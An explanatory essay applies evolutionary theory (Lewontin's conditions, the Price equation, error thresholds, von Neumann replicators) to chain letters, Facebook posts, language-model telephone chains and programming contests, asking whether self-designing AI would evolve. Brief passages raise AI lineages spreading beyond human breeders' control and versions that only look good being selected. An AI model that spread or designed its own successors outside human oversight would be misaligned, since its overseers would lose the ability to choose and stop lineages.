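# Copying, variation and selection in texts, software and machine designs, and whether self-replicating AI would evolve

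## What copying, variation and selection require

In evolution by natural selection, a population changes because some members leave more descendants than others, and the descendants resemble them. Charles Darwin described this in 1859 for plants and animals. He thought it also happened among words, which compete for use in a language, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that he meant this literally. Later writers extended the idea to tunes, religions, tools and scientific theories. The newest candidates are artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which now do a growing share of the work of designing their successors.

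In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects some form of evolution to emerge among AI systems that build their successors, but one that differs radically from biological evolution. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. People also decide, at least for now, which AI systems get computing resources, and so which lineages (chains of ancestors and descendants linked by copying) grow. Whether these differences take AI systems outside Darwin's theory, or only change which part of the theory explains their evolution, depends on what the theory requires, which is less than one might suppose.

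### Three conditions without genes

The most common statement of the requirements comes from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population differ (variation). Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness, which is roughly the average number of offspring or copies that go on to reproduce). Parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations (heredity). The population evolves while all three conditions hold.

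The third condition was slightly wrong, and Lewontin later reworded it. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives a counterexample. Tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, but in the next generation height makes no difference to reproduction. Fitness is then not heritable, yet the population has become taller. The trait, rather than fitness, has to pass from parent to offspring. Lewontin's 1980 version therefore requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

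Lewontin pointed out that the conditions don't require genes, and that a population would evolve just as well if the resemblance came from culture. Its members don't have to be alive either. One of his examples is a set of test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed RNA with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutant molecules, and under some conditions the mutants multiplied faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted an inhibitor, a chemical that slows copying. Both the mutant and the original doubled every minute without the inhibitor, but with it the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. If supplies lasted, 41 minutes with the inhibitor would multiply the original about a thousandfold and the mutant about 1.5 million times. The mutant had this advantage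 only when the inhibitor was present, because fitness depends on the environment as well as on the version.

Selection does not require scarcity either. Lewontin notes that when two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, selection still occurs if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation to be random. He says selection can act on changes biased towards what is useful, although it may then explain less of the result.

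Reproduction is harder to do without. If disease kills more of one type than of another, the proportions of the two types change. Godfrey-Smith is inclined to count this culling as one part of evolution by natural selection that isn't enough on its own. By the same reasoning, a company that deletes the worst of its ten AI models has only culled them. Evolution in Lewontin's sense starts when the surviving models leave descendants.

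The zoologist Richard Dawkins made a similarly general claim. In *Memes*, the eleventh chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) bet that everywhere in the universe "all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities". On Earth that entity is DNA, but he saw no reason why it should remain the only one. He later defined a replicator as "anything of which copies are made". Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, observes that the weakest readings of the term would include human thumbs, and Dawkins's wording would include them too. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Dawkins also had a narrower category, the active replicator, which influences its own chances of replication. This narrower sense is the useful one, in which a replicator is something that leaves copies and whose features affect how many.

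Dawkins proposed the meme as a second replicator, defining it as a unit of cultural transmission such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a way of making pots. He argued that successful replicators combine longevity, fecundity (leaving many copies) and copying fidelity, and that fecundity matters much more than how long any one copy lasts. "Auld Lang Syne" survives because so many people remember it and so many songbooks include it. He admitted that his argument was shaky on fidelity, since people usually alter an idea when they pass it on. Critics of memes go further and argue that people often reconstruct ideas instead of copying them.

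Evolution may not need replicators. Godfrey-Smith argues that heredity only requires parent and offspring to be more alike than two individuals picked at random from the two generations, so copying doesn't have to meet an absolute standard of accuracy. Lewontin's conditions are therefore the safer test for unfamiliar cases, including the AI systems to which the researcher Dan Hendrycks has applied them. Dawkins's concept of the replicator fits best where copying is nearly exact, as it is with computer files.

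### Separating selection from everything else

The conditions settle whether a population can evolve. They give no measure of how much of a change selection caused. For that, biologists use an equation by George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London. Let $z$ be any measurable trait, $w$ the number of copies that an individual leaves, and $\Delta z$ the average difference between an individual and its copies. A bar marks an average over the population, and E is also an average. Then

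$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, times average fitness. The first term on the right, a covariance, measures how much the trait and the number of copies left vary together. The second is the average change in the trait from original to copy, weighted by the number of copies each original leaves. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

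The derivation starts from the average trait among the copies, $\mathrm{E}[w(z+\Delta z)]/\bar{w}$. Subtracting the old average $\bar{z}$ and multiplying by $\bar{w}$ gives $\mathrm{E}(wz) - \bar{w}\bar{z} + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, whose first two terms are the covariance of $w$ and $z$. Since this is only algebra, the equation is exact for anything with ancestors and descendants, as Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

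Suppose a text circulates in two versions, with 60 copies of version A and 40 of version B. If each B scores 1 and each A scores 0, the average score is B's share, 0.40. Each A is copied once, each B is copied twice, and readers throw the originals away. There are now 60 A's and 80 B's, so B's share is 80/140, or 0.571. In the equation, average fitness is 1.4 and the covariance is 0.80 − 0.56 = 0.24. Dividing 0.24 by 1.4 gives 0.171, which equals the rise in B's share.

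If copying errors turn 10% of B's 80 copies into A, B loses eight copies and its share falls to 72/140, or 0.514. If copyists who prefer B also deliberately rewrite as B 20% of the 60 copies made from A, B gains 12 copies and its share rises to 84/140, or 0.600.

| What happens | Change by selection | Change during copying | B's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy is exact | +0.171 | 0 | 0.571 |
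| 10% of B's copies decay into A | +0.171 | −0.057 | 0.514 |
| The same decay, and copyists rewrite 20% of A's copies as B | +0.171 | +0.029 | 0.600 |

Selection contributes the same amount in each case. In the last row, +0.029 is the sum of −0.057 from decay and +0.086 from rewriting. The equation puts accidents and improvements into the same term, so we can distinguish them only by examining the copyists.

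Rewriting alone can also make a variant more common. If every text yields exactly one copy and copyists turn 20% of the A's into B's, B's share rises from 0.40 to 0.52 without selection. Someone who saw only the rising share could easily mistake it for the result of selection.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle 2020) shows how closely the effects of biased copying can resemble those of selection. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five members of the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In the first run, selection favoured simplicity because singers with simple songs attracted more pupils. In the second, there was no selection. Pupils chose teachers at random, but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, selection opposed simplicity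 because singers with complicated songs attracted more pupils, but the pupils simplified what they heard by more than enough to cancel that advantage. Songs became simpler along nearly identical curves in all three runs.

Nettle explains that the transmission term usually averages out to about zero for genes, so biologists can infer selection from a sustained trend. That inference fails for anything that people copy or that an AI system redesigns. A series of increasingly capable AI models would not be evidence of selection unless someone had also recorded which models left descendants.

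Some theorists consider the equation empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to hear that, and that the equation is meant to define selection, not to predict it. Nettle concedes that breaking down the change in one generation does not predict the change in the next, when fitnesses and copying habits may differ. Using the equation also requires knowing who descends from whom, which is often unclear when an idea has several sources. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends it to cases in which parenthood comes in degrees.

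### Changes made on purpose

Guided variation is change that somebody makes to improve a copy. The standard evidence that genetic mutation works differently comes from an experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück in the 1940s, described in Mesoudi's *Cultural Evolution* (2011). They exposed separate colonies of initially identical bacteria to a virus. If the virus had caused the mutations that made bacteria resistant, all the colonies should have ended up about equally resistant. If the mutations arose by chance, a few colonies would have them and others would not. The colonies differed widely, so the mutations had arisen whether or not the bacteria needed them.

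Inventors do consider what is needed, though perhaps with less foresight than they later claim. Mesoudi cites historical studies suggesting that the direction of technical change looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. He adds that nobody has tested whether new variants arise in response to need as carefully in culture as Luria and Delbrück did in bacteria.

A second departure from genetics is Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of improvements acquired during use or learning. It is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and the textbook example is a giraffe that stretches its neck and has longer-necked young as a result. August Weismann's experiments in the late 1880s counted against this in animals, because mice whose tails he had cut off bore young with whole tails. Lamarckian inheritance is routine in technology. James Watt took apart a Newcomen steam engine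 in the 1760s and gave it a separate chamber for condensing the steam, and other builders adopted the improved engine. Watt's change was also guided, but that describes where the change came from, not whether it was passed on to later copies.

Mesoudi concludes that culture is Darwinian but not neo-Darwinian. It has variation, competition and inheritance, but lacks the blind mutation and the barrier to inheriting acquired traits that twentieth-century genetics added to the theory. That seems right as a matter of definition. But Godfrey-Smith's reservation still applies, because the better copyists are at improving what they copy, the less selection explains. If a capable AI system designs a good successor at the first attempt, the designer's ability explains most of the design's quality.

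### How exact copying has to be

Selection can accumulate improvements only if copies keep them. Suppose that a text has $L$ symbols and that each symbol comes out wrong with probability $u$, independently of the others. The chance of an exact copy is then

$$(1-u)^L$$

The chance of a perfect copy falls as the text gets longer or the error rate rises. With one error per thousand symbols, a text of 100 symbols is copied perfectly about 90% of the time, a text of 1,000 symbols 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 symbols less than 1% of the time.

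The chemist Manfred Eigen drew the consequence in 1971. Let the best version leave $s$ copies for every one that its rivals leave, and let every error turn it into a rival. Its exact copies multiply by $s(1-u)^L$ in each round while the rivals multiply by 1, so it holds its place only if

$$s(1-u)^L > 1$$

This limit is called the error threshold. At one error per thousand symbols, a version with a twofold advantage can be about 690 symbols long. Beyond that length, errors destroy it faster than selection restores it. Version B in the worked example leaves two copies for every one of A's, so it would survive any decay rate below one half. With 10% decay and no rewriting, its share levels off after many rounds at 0.80, where losses from decay balance gains from selection.

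The biologist Ronald Fisher proved that without mutation, average fitness in a population with fixed fitnesses can only rise. Mutation also removes this guarantee. Harris notes that the version that leaves the most offspring may then lose to one whose offspring tolerate errors better. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. For example, suppose one version leaves three copies, of which 40% still work, and another leaves two, of which 90% work. The second version wins because it averages 1.8 working descendants to the first's 1.2.

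The threshold rests on assumptions that people often violate. A copyist who corrects a misprint reverses an error, and one who compares several sources can filter errors out. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd in which learners who favour the majority's practice keep it stable across a population, even though each of them copies badly. Evolution can therefore still occur when copying is unfaithful, but it needs stronger selection or this kind of correction to make up for the losses.

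### A description that serves twice

Copying a machine is harder than copying a text, because something has to build the copy. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. The machine can't simply build whatever a complete description of itself specifies, because that description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

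Von Neumann's solution was to use one description in two ways. His machine has a constructor, which reads a description and builds what it specifies; a copier, which duplicates a description symbol by symbol without acting on it; and a controller, which operates both. The description specifies these three parts but not itself. The controller first runs the constructor, which builds a new machine without a description. It then runs the copier and inserts the duplicate description into the new machine. The new machine now has everything its parent had and can reproduce in the same way.

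The scheme also determines which changes are inherited. If the parent's arm bends, the offspring's arm is still straight, because nothing writes the damage back into the description. An error in the description passes to the offspring and any later generations. If the error spoils the constructor or the copier, the line usually dies out. If it falls in the instructions for some additional device, the offspring differs from its parent but can still reproduce, so selection can act on the difference. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

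Without a description, a copier has to work from the product alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a guest who tastes a cake and tries to bake it at home will probably arrive at a different recipe. If the guest has the written recipe, they can pass it on intact even if they burn their first cake.

No replicator does all of this alone. Lewontin objected to calling genes "self-replicating" because the cell's proteins make them, using the old genes as models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* compares this machinery to a photocopier, which makes the copy while its users look only at the page. Self-replication is best understood as a system's production of a working copy of itself while its environment supplies materials and machinery. The amount of help varies, since von Neumann's machine needed a stock of parts, while a program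 that copies itself needs a computer that somebody else built and pays for.

### Breeders and the absence of breeders

In breeder selection, people decide which versions to copy, as farmers do with crops and livestock. In natural selection, nobody sets a criterion, and versions spread through whatever causes more copies of them to be made. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction unimportant for biological theory. The Price equation supports his view, since it represents selection with the same covariance whether the cause is a drought or a pigeon breeder.

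Whether someone is choosing matters a great deal, though, to anyone who has to live with the results. A breeder selects animals for a purpose and can stop breeding a line that turns out badly. When no one is choosing, a version can spread even if it harms whatever carries it. Lewontin reports that in one strain of the mould *Aspergillus*, a defective particle crowds out the normal one inside the cell, although individuals that carry only the defective kind die. Habits can spread in the same way. In nineteenth-century Italy, women went from having about five children to about two. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman argued that women learned the preference for small families from peers and from others of their mothers' generation, so it spread even though those who adopted it left fewer children.

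Many cases lie in between. Spiegelman's team chose the chemicals in the tube and left the molecules to compete. Customers who each pick a product for their own reasons may together produce a trend that none of them wanted. A practical test is whether somebody can inspect a version, dislike it and stop it from being copied. Even a breeder who can do this selects only on what is visible, so a version that merely looks good will spread as fast as one that is good. In Harris's model, people act as breeders by setting how much computing each program's descendants receive, while the programs determine what those descendants are.

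### What AI models pass on

Most current AI models consist of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Training sets the weights by repeatedly giving the model examples or tasks, measuring how far its output falls short, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the shortfall. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, producing a modified descendant.

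A trained model's weights are stored in a file, which computers copy with error checks that bring the error rate $u$ close to zero. The error threshold therefore hardly constrains models, even those with billions of weights. The file also has both of the uses von Neumann described, since a computer can run the model or copy the file without running it. But models have no equivalent of Weismann's barrier. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that are copied, so Lamarckian inheritance is normal.

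A successor system is an AI system that an earlier one designed, trained or modified. It need not inherit any weights, because the earlier system may have written only the training program or supplied only the examples. Researchers would therefore need to measure how closely the successor resembles the earlier system, since Lewontin's heredity condition fails without some resemblance.

### Four questions

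Chain letters, programs, building instructions and AI models differ in nearly every detail, but the same questions apply to each.

1. What passes from original to copy, and how exactly? A whole text, a description, a file of weights and a habit learned by watching differ enormously in fidelity.
2. Where do the changes come from? Copying errors leave the work of improvement to selection, while guided variation can do much of it in advance.
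3. What decides which versions spread? A breeder may set the criterion, or nobody may.
4. Whose purposes does the spread serve? Dawkins warned that purpose is only a metaphor when applied to genes and memes, and Godfrey-Smith finds no further fact about who "ultimately" benefits once it is known what survived and multiplied. The question is therefore about the people who copy, use or pay for a version, and about any AI system capable of having aims of its own: do they get what they wanted, or does the version spread regardless?

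## Chain letters and other copied texts

A chain letter is a text with instructions to copy it and pass it on. Burkardt's *The Curse in the Mailbox* (2014) reproduces a typical one, supposedly a prayer that had been around the world four times. Recipients had 24 hours to send it, with four copies, to people they wished good luck, and anyone who broke the chain would supposedly have bad luck. According to VanArsdale's *Chain Letter Evolution* (1998), Europeans circulated letters of supposedly divine origin for centuries, and shorter, more secular ones appeared in the United States after 1900. He estimates that billions of these "luck" letters circulated over the following hundred years. He argues that some picked up copying errors, offhand comments and calculated innovations that helped them prevail over other letters.

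### A family tree from 33 photocopies

The physicist Charles Bennett collected chain letters as a hobby. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, traced the descent of 33 of them, dating from 1980 to 1995. The letters averaged about 2,000 characters and clearly had a common origin, but they had 15 different titles and 25 names for the supposed original author. Nearly all were faded photocopies of typescripts. Bennett and colleagues inferred that people photocopied a letter until it was barely legible, and then somebody retyped it, introducing a batch of changes.

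To build a tree they needed a measure of similarity. The usual method in genetics lines up matching passages in order, and it failed on two letters whose sentences somebody had rearranged. It also grouped three short letters together only because short texts have less room for differences. Bennett and colleagues used file compression instead. A compression program shortens a file by finding repetition, so two letters that share passages take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of letter $x$ and $C(xy)$ is the size of both letters compressed together, their relatedness is

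$$R = \frac{C(x)+C(y)-C(xy)}{C(xy)}$$

Relatedness scores range from 0 for unrelated letters to 1 for identical ones. For example, if two letters compress to 1,000 bytes each but to only 1,250 bytes together, their relatedness is the 750 bytes saved divided by 1,250, or 0.6. Standard software converts these scores into a tree. The researchers had to choose the root themselves and placed it near one of the oldest dated letters.

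The tree was almost "perfect", meaning that letters sharing a feature nearly always sat on the same branch. The older letters had prayers for titles and came from "The Netherlands". At one point in the tree, the title became "With love all things are possible", the Netherlands became New England, and a General Welch became Gene Welch. Welch's winnings rose from $775,000 to $7,755,000, then fell to $7,755. On another branch, a payment of $70,000 grew to $470,000 and St Jude first appeared.

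The passages essential to a chain letter stayed the same, while unfamiliar names changed constantly, presumably because a typist can't tell that "Carlo Craduit" is a mistake. In most of the early letters, General Welch "lost his life" and something happened before "his" death. In later ones, Gene Welch "lost his wife" and it happened before "her" death. The change from "life" to "wife" could have been a slip, but the change from "his" to "her" suggests that somebody noticed the new meaning and corrected the pronoun to fit.

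One letter combined features from two distant branches, so its writer had probably worked from two letters. A simple tree can't represent a text with two parents. The sample also doesn't show how many copies each version left. Bennett and colleagues' claim that chain letters undergo natural selection is plausible, but applying the Price equation requires the number of descendants as well as the lines of descent. The mention of St Jude may have persuaded people to copy the letter, or an early recipient of that version may have had many friends to send it to.

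### Half a billion status updates

*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) studied messages that Facebook users copied from one another's status updates between April 2009 and October 2011. Facebook had no "Share" button yet, so people copied a friend's text, pasted it into their own update and sometimes edited it. The researchers searched for words such as "copy", "paste" and "repost" and grouped similar texts into 4,087 families, which contained over 460 million individual copies. They traced each post to the most similar earlier post by a friend, and counted it as a mutation if no friend had posted exactly the same text.

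The study's main example was a post that began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and ended by asking readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. One early version had more than 470,000 copies. Across versions of this post, 89% of copies were exact, a mutation rate of 0.11. By the error-threshold formula, a version copied this accurately needs to produce only about 12% more copies than its rivals to persist. Changes clustered at the ends of messages, where people missed a few words when selecting the text or added a comment.

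A few versions of each message were enormously popular and most were hardly copied at all. It would be natural to credit the popular ones with better wording, but Adamic and colleagues found that a model without any selection produced much the same pattern. In this model, called a Yule process, every existing copy is equally likely to be copied next, and a fixed fraction of copies contain a change that starts a new version. When changes are rare and the process has run for a long time, the share of versions with exactly $y$ copies is

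$$\frac{1}{y(y+1)}$$

Half of all versions therefore have a single copy, while one in a hundred has at least 100 copies and one in a million has at least a million. The successful versions were lucky and appeared early. The real distributions had almost exactly this shape in 121 of the 123 largest families, and Adamic and colleagues concluded that most edits were neutral. They acknowledge that other processes can produce similar distributions, but they also tested the prediction that popularity should be less unequal in families with more frequent changes. This held closely wherever they could trace most of the copying.

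Selection did show up in particular phrases. The researchers compared versions that contained a phrase with versions of the same message that didn't.

| Phrase | Average copies, relative to versions without it |
|---|---|
| "see how many people" | 2.85 |
| "paste if you agree" | 2.84 |
| "please post this as" | 2.59 |
| "if you love your" | 2.00 |
| "status for at least" | 1.99 |
| "proud to be a" | 1.79 |

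Another successful formula was the taunt that 95% of readers won't copy a message but the admirable 5% will. Versions with "won't" followed by "will" averaged 10.98 copies, against 7.05 for versions overall. The formula appeared in 144 families, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it, or one of their friends, had already used it in another message. Versions that accidentally included Facebook's menu text were a quarter as popular as versions without it.

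These comparisons are observational. A phrase added to a message early has had more time to be copied, and people who add such phrases may have more friends, or friends more willing to pass messages on. Still, the same few phrases did well in dozens of unrelated messages, which is hard to explain by luck alone.

Different versions also succeeded with different audiences. On a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), users who posted the health-care versions averaged −0.87, while those who posted a version complaining about taxes averaged +0.97. Users who posted a joke version, which said that no one should be without a beer, averaged +0.22. Among users who posted versions unrelated to health care, 93% had a friend who had posted a health-care version, so the parodies seem to have depended on the original for their audience.

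No one controlled which messages spread, because each user decided only whether to post one. Together, those decisions could defeat the purpose of everyone involved. One appeal for help in finding an abducted child circulated in versions that gave the same car and licence plate but placed the abduction in Kentucky, Canada or Quebec. The people who posted it presumably wanted to help, but a false location would not help find the child. Facebook did control the conditions for copying. Before April 2009, a short character limit left little room for both a message and instructions to copy it. Facebook later introduced the "Share" button, which copies a post exactly, and *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that the button made copying and pasting largely pointless.

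### Rebuilding a text instead of copying it

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that copying keeps most ideas recognisable as they spread. In a passage that *Cultural Evolution* quotes, he argues that cultural items are "produced again and again", each production prompting others, but that people don't usually copy one from another. They take a hint from what they see or hear and fill in the rest from what they already know. Different starting points therefore tend to lead to the same few forms, which Sperber calls attractors.

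Suppose that nine readers out of ten write version B whichever version they receive, and the tenth always writes A. Then 90% of the copies are B in every generation. The population is stable, but no copy depends on its original. Lewontin's heredity condition fails completely, and selection cannot act, because a version that attracted twice as many readers would not change what those readers wrote. In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) make the general case with a computer model in which such convergent changes alone produce and maintain a culture. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013) provides experimental support with the finding stated in its title, and treats learners' biased errors as a form of mutation.

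Attraction explains several details in the two studies of copied texts. Somebody changed "his" to "her" once the text said Welch had lost his wife, and meaningful words survived retyping better than odd names did. On Facebook, one game asked users to add their place of birth, so nearly every copy was a mutation, but many users independently produced the same text because they were born in the same large cities.

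Reconstruction from general knowledge can't explain the family tree. Nobody who rebuilt a chain letter that way would come up with both St Jude and $470,000. "The next 24 hours" isn't obviously more natural than "the rest of the day", yet each phrase persisted on its own branch of the health-care message. Arbitrary details like these are the best evidence of copying. But photocopiers and the paste command make copying easy, and Sperber's objection has much more force against a story that people retell from memory.

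The two explanations are harder to tell apart when nobody knows who copied what. Olivier Morin studied why Renaissance portraits increasingly showed sitters looking straight at the viewer, and argued that people generally find a direct gaze appealing. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) concedes that painters may have copied the most successful portraits, which happened to have a direct gaze, or that each painter may have learned an older style and made the gaze more direct. Which description fits may depend on whether one counts portraits or painters.

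### Changes that outrun selection

The psychologist Liane Gabora accepts that culture evolves but denies that it does so by natural selection. She bases her argument in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, Gabora (2013), on a difference in speed. Each round of selection takes a generation, whereas learning can change an animal many times in a day. If animals passed on everything they learned, Gabora argues, the learned changes would accumulate fast enough to overwhelm the effects of selection.

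Lamarckian inheritance is normal in culture. People rework an idea repeatedly before they pass it on, and nothing erases the changes. Gabora also finds nothing in culture that works like von Neumann's description, which a machine both follows and copies. A city plan, for example, has instructions for building a city but not for making more city plans. She concludes that selection explains a process only if the inheritance of acquired changes is negligible. She proposes that culture instead evolves through "communal exchange", a looser sharing of changes that she thinks also preceded natural selection in early life.

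Chain letters are a partial exception to her point about self-copying. A reader interprets the instructions and acts on them, while a photocopier duplicates the same words without interpreting them. The text is therefore used in both of the ways von Neumann described, although it does not produce the reader or the photocopier.

Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024), in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, dispute the broader claim by criticizing a later model by Gabora and Mike Steel. In that model, a fixed population of self-maintaining chemical networks acquires useful changes and shares them, without births, deaths or competition. Zachar and colleagues object that the model assumes every change is beneficial, so the population's improvement is unsurprising. The model in effect describes an infection from which nobody recovers. When they added degradation and imperfect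 replication, improvements stopped accumulating. Organisms also acquire many changes that don't help them, such as lost teeth, and some process has to remove the harmful ones. They add that natural selection works whether or not organisms inherit acquired traits. Plants, for example, evolve by natural selection even though they don't set aside their reproductive cells early in life as many animals do.

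Zachar and colleagues are right on the logic, since selection and rewriting can operate at once, as they did with versions A and B. But that leaves open how much selection contributes compared with rewriting, and Gabora may well be right about cases in which people rework nearly everything they pass on. She says that acquired change "swamps the phylogenetic signal", meaning the traces of descent. It plainly didn't in chain letters, or the tree would have been muddled. On Facebook, 89% of the copies of the health-care message were exact.

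Her argument does fit the origin of some versions. The beer joke and the complaint about taxes were probably deliberate rewrites for a different audience, and VanArsdale's "calculated innovations" were also deliberate. Selection acts after people write such versions, when some get thousands of copies and others get none. It didn't assemble those texts from small random errors.

### Attraction and selection together

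Several writers think the dispute over attraction is smaller than it looks. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, attribute part of it to two meanings of "attraction". The broad meaning covers any directional process in culture, including selection, while the narrow one covers only how people transform what they receive, which can operate alongside selection.

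The philosopher Tim Lewens prefers a narrow sense and shows how attraction and selection might work together. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) compares attraction to the way an animal's development makes some variations easier to produce than others. Such biases determine which variations are available for selection. In his example of a ship's compass, design B works better than design A and is also easier to understand, so people who see a B can work out how to build one without copying every detail. B becomes common through attraction. Suppose an even better design, C, is easier to discover for someone who already knows how to make B. The more people who make B, the more likely it is that one of them will discover C. Natural selection also explains complex adaptations in this way, by multiplying the starting points for the next improvement.

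Lewens notes that a better design may be harder to understand than a worse one, in which case attraction works against it. He also notes that one well-informed person can make considerable progress on a design without a multiplying population of competing versions. Thomas Edison, for example, received a report on an earlier German telephone in 1875 and quickly sketched several alternatives, borrowing from his own previous work.

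How much selection matters has to be measured case by case. In *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems* (2014), Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues measured it in four groups of eight people playing a communication game. They compared a model in which signs spread by chance with models in which players favoured some signs over others. The selection models together explained most of the data. In the best-fitting version, players kept their own signs until they met a better one.

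### Texts passed between language models

A transmission chain is an experimental version of the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932. The first participant receives a text and passes on a version of it, the second works from that version, and so on. Each text has exactly one successor, so selection between versions is impossible and any trend must come from changes in transmission. Researchers have recently replaced the people with language models, which don't learn from one step to the next.

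In a preliminary test, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) passed a story through a single chain of 50 model agents. The story changed in bursts separated by periods of stability. The word "magic" lasted almost throughout, while "learn" disappeared after a few steps. *Searching for Structure* (2024) gave pairs of models invented languages with random words for sets of coloured shapes, and the models gradually made the words more structured. The researchers then ran six chains of eight generations in which new agents learned only part of a language. In one published vocabulary, nearly all words for a single object end in "-su", while words for two objects end in "-pepi" and words for three in "-pitite".

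Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran the most systematic test. They started with 20 texts by people and used six language models from 2023 and 2024. The models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each combination the researchers ran five chains of 50 steps and measured how toxic (rude or disrespectful), positive, difficult and long the texts were. They then fitted a straight line relating the value at the end of a chain, $x_{50}$, to the value at the start, $x_0$:

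$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves any starting value towards $I/(1-s)$. Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor and define its strength as $1-s$, which they treat as running from 0 to 1. For example, if the property is length and we use invented values of 300 for $I$ and 0.4 for $s$, a text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 700 after one chain and 580 after a second, approaching 500. A text of 100 characters would grow towards the same length.

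Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero, but the other properties had no common direction. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Positivity changed little when models only rephrased, and more when they had greater freedom. In general, looser tasks produced a stronger pull, which was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Sperber's theory would lead us to expect this, since a writer with more to fill in relies more on existing habits. The straight line leaves out some detail, because with both Llama models the texts ended up in two clusters of positivity, which no single attractor can describe.

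Some of these tendencies came from training. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after they were fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning seemed to strengthen the pull towards low toxicity, and it moved the attractors towards shorter and more difficult texts. A single answer may not reveal such tendencies. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic writing than the smaller Llama 3 model at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's. Developers usually test and fine-tune models on single answers, which in this case would have led them to choose Mistral.

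## Programs that people copy and improve

Chain letters and Facebook posts had no agreed measure of quality, so it was hard to tell whether the popular versions were better or just luckier. Programs are easier to judge, because anyone can run two of them on the same task and compare the results. This makes them useful for studying how much of an improvement comes from selection and how much from the skill of the people who write the changes.

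### Contests with open code

From 1998 to 2012 the software company MathWorks ran week-long contests in its programming language, MATLAB. Each contest set a problem too large for any program to solve exactly in the time available, so contestants wrote programs that found approximate solutions, which could always be improved. After a computer scored each entry, the organisers published the score, the code and the author's username. Everyone else could then learn from the code or "steal it", as MathWorks puts it in *Coding in a Petri Dish*.

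Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 19 of these contests in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*. Each contest had between 63 and 202 participants, and the 19 contests received 47,967 entries in total. The score combined how well a program solved the problem, how fast it ran and, with less weight, how simple its code was. The prizes were trivial (a T-shirt, for example), so people competed mainly for reputation.

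Miu and colleagues measured copying by counting shared lines. If line $j$ appears $x_j$ times in one entry and $y_j$ times in another, the similarity of the two entries is

$$\frac{2\sum_j \min(x_j,y_j)}{\sum_j (x_j+y_j)}$$

The similarity is 0 for entries with no lines in common and 1 for entries with exactly the same lines. Copying a 100-line program and rewriting five of its lines gives a similarity of 190/200, or 0.95. The measure ignores the order of the lines, which matters little because the same lines would rarely work in a different order. It counts any altered line as new, so a contestant who copied a program and renamed all its variables would seem to have written most of it from scratch.

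Every entry after the first contained at least one line from an earlier one, and only 3.8% of entries had new lines for half or more of their code. The programming language itself explains little of this overlap, since entries from different contests shared only eight lines on average, compared with 200 for entries from the same contest. Contestants also copied selectively. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the program that was leading at the time, but only 26% were that similar to later entries that had failed to beat it.

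The contests therefore met Lewontin's conditions. Entries differed, the better ones attracted more copies, and the copies resembled their originals. The best entry in a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first. MathWorks set the criterion, as a breeder would, but the contestants decided what to copy. Simplicity counted for less in the score than results and speed, and MathWorks recalls that the algorithms improved very quickly but the code wasn't always pretty.

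### Tweaks and leaps

Only about 6% of entries beat the current leader. Most contestants avoided risk by submitting what Miu and colleagues call tweaks, which are small changes to the leading program. Others submitted leaps, which are programs that had little in common with it.

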